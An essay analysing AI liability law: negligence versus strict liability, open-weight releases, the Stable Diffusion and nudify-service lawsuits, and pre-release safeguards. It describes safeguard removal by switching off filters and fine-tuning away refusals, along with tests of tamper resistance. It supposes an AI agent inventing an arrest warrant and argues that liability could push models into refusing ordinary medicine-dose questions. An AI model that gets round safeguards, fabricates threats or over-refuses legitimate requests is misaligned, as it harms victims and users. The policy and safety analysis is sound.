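If the supplier is strictly liable for the unpaid 80 percent, it withdraws the model, because it would lose money with or without the filter. With the filter, it would pay $10 million for the filter and $16 million in damages, for a net loss of $11 million. Without the filter, it would lose $25 million. Under a negligence rule that frees it from liability once it filters, it pays only for the filter and keeps $5 million.

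| Rule for the provider | What the provider does | Its profit | Value to society after harm and safeguards | Harm left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Sells without a filter | $15m | $50m | $40m |
| Strict liability for the unpaid share | Withdraws | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence that ends once it filters | Filters and keeps selling | $5m | $70m | $16m |

A negligence rule looks clearly best in this example, although it leaves people like the woman in hospital with $16 million of uncompensated harm. But small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

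The provider needs another $11 million, or $11,000 from each deployer, to survive strict liability. If the deployers can afford that, strict liability is the better rule, because the model stays on the market, society still gains $70 million and the victims receive full compensation. A provider is more likely to be able to pass on the cost if its customers keep most of the model's benefits than if the benefits go to people who pay nothing for them.

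Suppose prices are fixed again, but the model is worth only $25 million to society. Even with the filter, the harm and the safeguard together cost $30 million, so society would be better off without the model. Under negligence, the provider still makes its $5 million and stays in the market. Strict liability makes it leave, which this time is the right outcome.

A negligence rule can also drive away a provider that filters, if courts mistakenly hold it liable. With $5 million to spare and $16 million of harm remaining, the provider can survive only if the chance of being held liable despite filtering is below about 31 percent. Legal fees lower that threshold. DuPont left the market for permanent implants even while it was winning in court. Damages far above the actual harm, such as those Illinois once allowed for every fingerprint scan, would lower the threshold further.

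### Rules for deployers alone can backfire

Rules for one layer of the supply chain can also reduce the effort the other puts into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. A regulator first sets minimum levels of safety. The two firms then agree how to split their revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of what it contributes, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one firm.

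In a simple version, every cost and revenue figure is 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50, and earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.40, which is below the finished product's existing safety level.

But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway, so it contributes nothing. The specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum, because going further would cost more than it would earn. Safety falls by a fifth, the developer's profit rises to 0.20, and the specialist's falls to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire.

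Setting minimums for both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms could not achieve this through a promise alone, because the specialist would do less than it promised once the developer had paid for its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that everyone complies with legal minimums. It doesn't directly cover damages, and a fraudulent debt collector may ignore a minimum if it can't pay the penalty anyway. The result is more relevant to honest deployers. If courts hold these deployers, but not the provider, to a modest standard of care, the provider may leave them to do safety work that it could have done more cheaply.

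### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends a modified negligence standard, partly because foundation models do a lot of good that their developers cannot charge for. In his example, someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it has good reason to make the model "clam up", even though most people who ask need to know.

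Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, proposes that the government subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development instead. In the worked example, a subsidy of $11 million would be just enough to keep the strictly liable provider in business. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers the question about medicine, because refusing would still save the developer money. To change the answer, the government would have to reward particular answers, which he considers impractical.

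Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with dynamite and pet tigers. People who use explosives or keep wild animals must pay for any resulting injuries, however careful they were. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

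His strongest argument is that a court can find a developer negligent only for omitting a precaution that somebody can name. Suppose that, after installing its filter, the provider could spend $2 million on research that would prevent another $5 million of harm. Under strict liability for the unpaid 80 percent, the provider would fund the research because it would avoid $4 million in damages. Under negligence, the provider has already done what the court requires, so it would gain nothing from the research.

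Weil also argues that negligence law does not cover the release of a dangerous model if no known precaution would have made it safe. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find the release itself careless, just as it can blame a drug company for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. That answer works for a reckless release but is less convincing for the model worth $25 million, where a victim would have to prove that a filtered product with many satisfied users did slightly more harm than good.

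Weil wants punitive damages mainly to account for the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he discusses letting people sue over accidents that were "nearly catastrophic". If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million, but a company that could never pay $1 trillion has little reason to take that harm into account. If a smaller accident of the same kind is a thousand times more likely, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages when that accident happens, and the company would then expect to pay $1 million. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

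Ramakrishnan thinks negligence deals better with insolvency. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme. The advanced one costs $40 million more but cuts the developer's expected losses by only $25 million, because the developer can never lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if courts treat that programme as reasonable care. It would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, instead of spending $10 million and expecting to lose another $50 million.

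On these numbers, negligence liability would be too weak to make the developer adopt the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan says it would also give the developer a significant incentive to do so. Even if courts required that programme, the basic one would cost the developer less, with an expected total of $60 million instead of $200 million. Yet the comprehensive programme is the best for society, since it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million.

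Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough on its own. The threat of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its models, because a record of known risks helps plaintiffs. Strict liability would only partly remove that problem, since evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate the risks.

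He would also change negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, as when an honest debt collector's AI agent invents an arrest warrant, the jury could infer carelessness without further proof. Developers would owe a duty of care over financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. A debtor who was frightened into paying but not physically hurt could then have a claim.

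### Leaving it to contract

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that tort liability could halt software innovation. The newsletter's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* recounts that contracts were long the main way to assign liability. Ball would like to revive that approach for commercial AI agents.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball proposes that AI systems acting for the provider and the customer negotiate a contract for each use, based on its risks. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. The contract could include compensation for third parties, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, the provider would be shielded from tort claims. Ball also offers a less radical compromise, in which developers who follow industry best practices would be safe from liability.

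Contracts have advantages between businesses. They can price each customer's risk, which would help with Hay and Spier's problem of harmless customers leaving. A firm also knows in advance what it will receive if the model fails. Ball, by contrast, compares tort lawsuits to a casino in which only a few people win large sums.

But the woman in hospital never signed a contract. One of Ball's readers objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes a stranger, which has little to do with contracts. Neither the provider nor the collector has much reason to write generous terms for her, and the shield would take away the claim she has now. Minimum terms could protect her, but then lawmakers would be deciding what the provider owes her, much as they do in a liability statute. Ball excludes catastrophic risks from the scheme because he thinks liability gives companies only a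 weak incentive to prevent them.

Others want to limit liability to protect small companies. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The worked example gives Frazier some support. If the filter costs $10 million however many customers a provider has, a provider with only 100 deployers would spend $10 million to prevent $3 million of harm, when its deployers could do the checks themselves for $2 million. Courts can take that difference into account under a negligence standard, but not under a rule that requires every provider to filter.

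### Insurance

Compulsory insurance for deployers could have some of the same effects as upstream liability. In the example, an insurer that priced only expected harm would charge each deployer $50,000 a year. If it could see that a deployer had done the checks, it would charge $20,000. The checks cost another $20,000, so the deployer would pay $40,000 in all and save $10,000. With the filter, a deployer would pay the same $20,000 premium plus $10,000 for its share of the filter, or $30,000 in all, so deployers would ask the provider to build it.

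How well insurance preserves the incentive to take care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell warned in 1986 that fully insured people may take no care if their premiums do not reflect how careful they are. An insurer may struggle to find out how carefully a firm checks its scripts, but it can easily find out which model the firm uses. Insurance may therefore encourage upstream safeguards more reliably than care by deployers.

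Some deployers could not afford the insurance premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such financial requirements can wrongly exclude people with few assets from an activity. A minimum-assets rule is blunter than compulsory insurance because it excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst accident.

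The debt collector is a harder case because insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. A legislature could require the insurer to pay the victim first and then pursue the collector. It could also set up a public fund, like the ones some American states have for people injured by uninsured drivers. In the example, a fund that covered the $16 million of harm left over under negligence would cost $16,000 per deployer. The fund would compensate victims without making the provider liable, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to prevent fraud.

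Providers may also have trouble getting insurance because the possible misuses are so varied. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have cited similar concerns when protecting makers of non-defective components from liability. For catastrophic risks, Ball suggests a collective scheme like the nuclear power industry's, which has government support.

### The cost to honest customers

In the example so far, the filter affects only wrongdoers. A real filter that stopped the voice model from playing a police officer would also hinder a company recording a crime novel or a police academy rehearsing difficult calls.

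Suppose the filter blocks a quarter of the model's lawful value, or $25 million. Society then gains $45 million with the filter and $50 million without it, so the filter is no longer worth having. But if the provider is liable whenever it does not filter, it will install the filter anyway, because it avoids $40 million in damages and, if its income also falls by a quarter, bears only $3.75 million of the $25 million loss. A court that compares the filter's $10 million cost with the $30 million of harm it prevents should also count what honest customers lose, or it could encourage this mistake.

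A better solution might be to check customers' identities and let the publisher and the police academy use the voice. Suppose this restores lawful use worth $20 million without adding harm. The provider would earn only $3 million of that, so it would pay for checks that cost $2 million but not $4 million, though society would gain from either.

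## Models released with open weights

If the voice-model provider had posted its model's weights for anyone to download, the debt collector would run the model on its own or rented computers. The provider would have no account to close and no recordings to check, and it might first learn of the calls from the news.

A provider that releases a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. It can no longer monitor use or suspend anyone, and it can't reliably identify users, because anyone who downloads the model can pass on copies. It can publish a corrected version, but a fraudster has no reason to install it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that developers cannot roll back all existing copies.

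A provider that posts a model's weights has in effect supplied everyone at once, including customers it would later want to refuse. An ordinary seller can't take back what it has already sold, but it can stop supplying a customer, as DuPont did when it stopped selling Teflon to Vitek in 1989.

A provider that hosts its own model can restrict a feature after releasing it, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation in its chatbot Grok to all users of the social network X, and people were soon using it to undress strangers in photographs. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, though this was too late to help the people now suing the company.

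### Two opposite conclusions

One argument treats the loss of control as a reason to excuse the provider:

1. A supplier is responsible for a customer's wrong only if it could have stopped or limited that wrong when it happened.
2. After release, the provider of an open-weight model cannot see or stop what deployers do.
3. The provider is therefore not responsible for their wrongs.

People often think about tools sold outright in this way. Several earlier cases seem to support the view, including the Betamax case and *G.T. v. Samsung*, in which Samsung had no control over the face data on its customers' phones.

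The opposing argument starts earlier:

1. Until release, the provider decides what the model learns, how to test it and whether to post it.
2. The provider knows that posting it will end this control for good, and that some people will remove the safeguards.
3. Anyone about to do something irreversible should take reasonable care to avoid the harm it could foreseeably cause.
4. The provider therefore owes that care before release, and a court should judge the release by what the provider knew or could have found out at the time.

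The first argument fails as a general rule because its first premise would excuse most careless manufacturers. A carmaker has no control over a car after selling it, but it is still liable for a crash caused by faulty brakes. Sony's lack of control mattered because the studios wanted to hold it liable for other people's copying, and Samsung's mattered because the Illinois law concerns who holds biometric data. Someone who sues over a careless release accuses the provider itself of wrongdoing, so neither case settles whether the provider is liable.

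The second argument is better, but it shows only that the provider owed some care. A careful provider might still have released the model, because the benefits were large or because no safeguard would have helped. The provider can also argue that a criminal who stripped out the safeguards broke the chain of causation. That defence is weaker if the release was careless because the safeguards were so easy to remove, just as it is weaker for a landlord who left the street door unlocked.

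The woman in hospital's best evidence against a hosted provider was the month of ignored complaints. The provider of an open-weight model has no account to close, so complaints matter mainly for its next release. She would instead have to challenge a decision the provider may have made two years before the call, and show that more care then would have prevented the call.

### Stable Diffusion and the "nudify" services

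The best-documented case of this kind is "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude pictures. Most of the victims are women and girls. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the rapid growth of these images to two very different releases in 2022.

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. It removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later found ways to get some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake sexual images of particular people.

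Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights four months later. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that blocked sexual images, but people who ran the model on their own computers could easily switch the filter off. Stability did not publicly report any testing for this kind of abuse. Other developers soon built tools that could learn a person's appearance from three to five photographs, and then apps that people could use without technical skill.

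Stability had trained the first versions on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images chosen with little selection. A 2023 study by Thiel at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, training on such images made it easier for other developers to produce modified versions that got past the filter.

The main American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These figures also cover material such as guides to grooming children, and they do not show which models people used. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on the anonymous message board 4chan, attributed 42.4 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family, almost four years after its first release.

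### The safeguard that Stability removed

In November 2022 Stability said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 of the model. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that users complained, and that one called the change "censorship". Far fewer people used version 2 than the versions before and after it. A later version produced a higher share of sexual content. Plaintiffs in a current lawsuit say this happened because Stability deliberately rolled back its restrictions to regain users.

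The lawsuit began in March 2026, when three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI. In July they added Stability as a defendant, alleging that an app on the perpetrator's phone had used Stability's image models to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Two more plaintiffs, whose complaints concern Grok, joined at the same time. The claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, as well as producing the material and benefiting from sex trafficking.

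Stability told reporters it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority, and said it had put robust safeguards in place. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the company is liable.

The claims that Stability produced the images or took part in trafficking look hard to establish, because it posted a model that somebody else built into an app. In *G.G. v. Salesforce*, by contrast, the software company had allegedly given Backpage years of tailored support. The developer of an open-weight model may never have heard of the app, although a paid licence or help from its engineers would change that.

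Negligence and defective design fit the facts better, and the history of version 2 is the plaintiffs' best evidence for both, because it lets them point to an alternative design that Stability released. It is harder to show what Stability knew in August 2022, because the Stanford study came out the following year. But by November 2022 Stability evidently understood that training data affected what its model could draw, so any later decision to loosen the filter is easier to criticise than the first release.

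Much may therefore depend on which version the app used. If it ran on version 1, the later rollback did not cause these plaintiffs' injuries, though it might have if the app ran on a newer model. The proposed class makes this problem larger because it is not limited to one app, and each app could have used a different version. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the class covers everyone in the United States whose image as a minor was used to make sexually explicit content through an app built on Stability's models.

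The allegations against xAI depend much more on what the company could see. One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph. xAI reported him once, but allegedly left out the generated images and did not give investigators his internet address when they asked. Stability could not have left such images out of a report, because it receives none from people using a downloaded model.

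### The operators and their victims

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2024) announced a lawsuit against the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify sites, under laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024).

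One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay the city $100,000 in civil penalties and stop running such sites, as the office reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts expected the litigation to raise wider questions about free speech.

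By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two of them. City Attorney David Chiu expected to win by default against at least three others, two of them Estonian companies, and was still trying to serve one more. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California (Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

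Victims of fake images might look further up the supply chain for a defendant, because the operators of the sites that make the images are often abroad and hard to find. A fake image also usually carries no mark identifying the site that made it, so the woman in the picture may not know whom to sue.

Suing the model's developer does not solve this, because the image may not show which model made it either. A plaintiff could ask a court to divide damages among developers according to each model's share of abusive images, as the trial judge in *Hamilton v. Beretta* did with handgun makers. But that verdict was overturned on appeal, and data from one message board would be a poor basis for calculating the shares.

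Legislatures have so far concentrated on services. Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised images of others without consent, and operators face fines of up to $500,000 (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). A federal judge refused xAI's request to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A ban on services can apply to a company that runs Grok, but it does not obviously reach one that posts a general image model and operates no service.

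### Sites that host modified models

Nudify apps often get their models from a distribution website rather than directly from the developer. Hugging Face is a general library for AI models. Civitai specialises in image and video models and is the largest source of versions adapted for sexual content.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them hosted on Civitai. People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the study examined closely, 96 percent depicted women, including Instagram users with few followers. The sites' terms banned sexual images made without consent, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement.

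A host cannot argue that it gave up control, because it can still search its own collection and delete files. It needs to do little investigation when a model carries a private person's name and comes with sexual sample images. Deleting the model makes it harder to find, though it does not recover existing copies, and Kamachee and colleagues found a site that archives Civitai's models specifically to get around its moderation. Many people who would download a model in two clicks will not look for it in an archive.

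In the United States, a host's first defence would probably be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection looks strong for a site that only stores files, but more doubtful for one that also helps to make them. Civitai reported that people used its site to train 446,000 adapters in 2024. Adapters are small add-ons that let a model generate a new subject or style. A victim could argue that the site helped to make those adapters.

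Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, which may partly explain why a hosting site is being sued over car photographs. EVOX Productions, which licenses pictures of cars, is suing Hugging Face, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 of its photographs. In October, all the defendants except Hugging Face asked the court to dismiss the case, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). No hosting site seems to have faced a comparable lawsuit or ruling over abuse images.

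### What a developer can do before release

A duty of care before release only makes sense if developers can take useful precautions. Until recently, there was little evidence that they could for language models. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and people can undo that training with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters.

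O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would stay safer if it had never learned dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second program to restore harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

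The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but as well as before on everything else. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on related text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data. The models were also small, and the test questions used harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. Adding a second safeguard helped with that, but none of the combinations tested held up when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the information. A developer who filters training data can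 therefore promise only that misuse will be harder.

The result also may not carry over well to images. A language model can contain very little information about dangerous viruses and still be excellent at most office work. Leaving nudity out of an image model affects many more lawful users, as Stability discovered. Removing only illegal images might not be enough, because the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that a model able to make explicit fakes of adults can make them of children too. A court would then have to decide how much lawful use a developer should give up.

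Developers can also test the worst case by modifying a copy of their own model as a criminal would and measuring what it can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that the copy still fell below its threshold for high risk. Testing only the unmodified model, with its filter on, would reveal little about how the model could be misused, because anyone can remove the filter.

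Staged release lets a developer study how people misuse a model before deciding whether to release the weights. It might, for example, offer only hosted access for the first six months. Stability ran a beta test before releasing Stable Diffusion, but reportedly did not use it to look for this kind of abuse.

Licence terms are the weakest safeguard. Kamachee and colleagues call them effectively unenforceable for open weights because the developer rarely learns who has broken them. They may still influence an established company that does not want to lose its licence, but they will not deter a nudify service that hides its owners' names.

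### Compared with what?

A developer accused of a careless release often replies that people could have done the same harm without its model. The marginal-risk test accounts for this defense by counting only the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Suppose people make 10,000 abusive images a month with existing models. A developer releases a new model, and the total rises to 11,000, including 6,000 made with the new model. The release added only 1,000 images, because most of the new model's abusive users switched from other models. A safeguard on the new model might prevent far fewer than 6,000 images, since some people would switch back.

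How much an open-weight release adds to the risk of misuse depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. When Stable Diffusion came out, DALL-E 2 could already make realistic images, but it refused most sexual requests, and Photoshop took time and skill. Stable Diffusion and the tools that followed it therefore made it much easier to create a fake nude of a classmate. A comparison based only on whether tools could already make realistic images would miss this difference. The right comparison is with what a likely wrongdoer could otherwise have used, with similar expense and effort and a similar chance of getting caught.

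This defence was stronger for Stability's later versions, because anyone could still use version 1. But it would be odd to let Stability rely on a danger it had created itself.

The marginal risk test can also excuse every developer at once. If five companies release similar models in the same month, each can argue that the other four would have caused the harm anyway. In similar tort cases, where two carelessly lit fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts have held that neither person could escape liability by pointing to the other. Marginal risk is therefore most useful for deciding whether a safeguard's benefits justified its burden, and is a poor reason to reject a claim from a victim who can prove which model made her picture.

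### Regulating the people who modify models

The person who removes a model's safeguards is more obviously to blame than the developer who trained it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how governments might regulate such people. There are many of them. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models from hobbyists and large companies, including many modified versions of other models.

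Governments could regulate people who modify open-weight models, require the original developers to reduce the risk of harmful modification, or rely on existing tort law and voluntary guidance. Regulating modifiers directly would burden thousands of harmless start-ups, and the worst offenders would ignore the rules. Many duties for original developers, such as monitoring customers or limiting what they may change, are impractical once the weights are public. Under tort law, victims would have to prove carelessness with little information about how the model was built.

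Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance and require the original developers to consider likely modifications before release. If that proved insufficient, they suggest regulating a modifier only when the original model is already subject to regulation and the modifier either has knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

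This would give regulators a clear power over a known company that strips out safeguards and sells the result. It would do less about nudify services. If the rules cover only the most powerful models, they exclude modest image generators and everyone who modifies them. Britain has tried a more direct approach for the worst cases. Williams and colleagues note that its Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such a law applies however powerful the original model was, and it doesn't target the developer of a general model that someone else adapted.

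Rules for modifiers can work alongside liability for the original developer, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would usually keep that liability in place. A modifier who deliberately builds an abuse tool deserves most of the blame, but may be anonymous or have no money.

### What liability could cost

Open weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments without asking a company's permission. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered and unfiltered models for this purpose. If developers stopped releasing weights because they feared lawsuits, some research on making open models safer would stop too.

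Developers could give trusted researchers private access instead. That would preserve part of the benefit, but the company would choose who studies its product and might exclude critics. Limiting liability to careless releases is better because developers would remain free to publish a model after reasonable filtering and testing.

Open models also let a small firm build a product without depending on a larger competitor. Liability could weaken this competition, because a developer that gives its model away cannot cover expected damages by raising its price. A large company that publishes weights to attract business to its paid services could probably cover these damages anyway, but a university laboratory probably could not. This is one argument for an exclusion like Europe's for free software supplied outside commerce.

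The hardest objection to liability is that the best open-weight models now come from China. An American victim would have to find a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese developer, serve the developer abroad, and collect any judgment. Lathem avoided a lawsuit in Illinois because others had brought its time clocks into the state, and a developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download might try a similar argument. If American developers withdrew their open models and the Chinese ones remained, victims would suffer much the same harm and have fewer defendants they could realistically sue.

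*From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 66.5 percent of the nudified videos it found to Wan, a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit, Wan accounted for 40 percent of the results in sexual forums and 16 percent in ordinary ones. Among videos on Civitai, however, it accounted for 94 percent of the sexual ones and 91 percent of the rest, so some of its share of nudified videos reflects its general popularity.

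Many users avoided the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 and stayed with a version that gave them what they wanted, which also supports the objection. But this doesn't mean American developers should owe no care at all. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested used less than 1 percent of the computing for training, and few companies would abandon open models over so small a burden. The objection is much stronger against strict liability for every misuse, which a developer could avoid only by keeping its weights private.

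Courts can also reach some of the people who bring a foreign model to market. An American or European firm that builds one into its product can be liable itself, so it has a reason to check how the developer trained and tested the model. Alibaba does business in the United States and has more to lose there than an anonymous laboratory. Hugging Face distributes Wan, and a court could order the site to remove a version made for abuse even if the original developer never appeared in court. If hosts were liable for every general model they store, though, they might delete the ones that researchers and small firms depend on. Requiring hosts to act on specific complaints, and to look for models openly advertised for making sexual images of real people, would carry much less of that risk.
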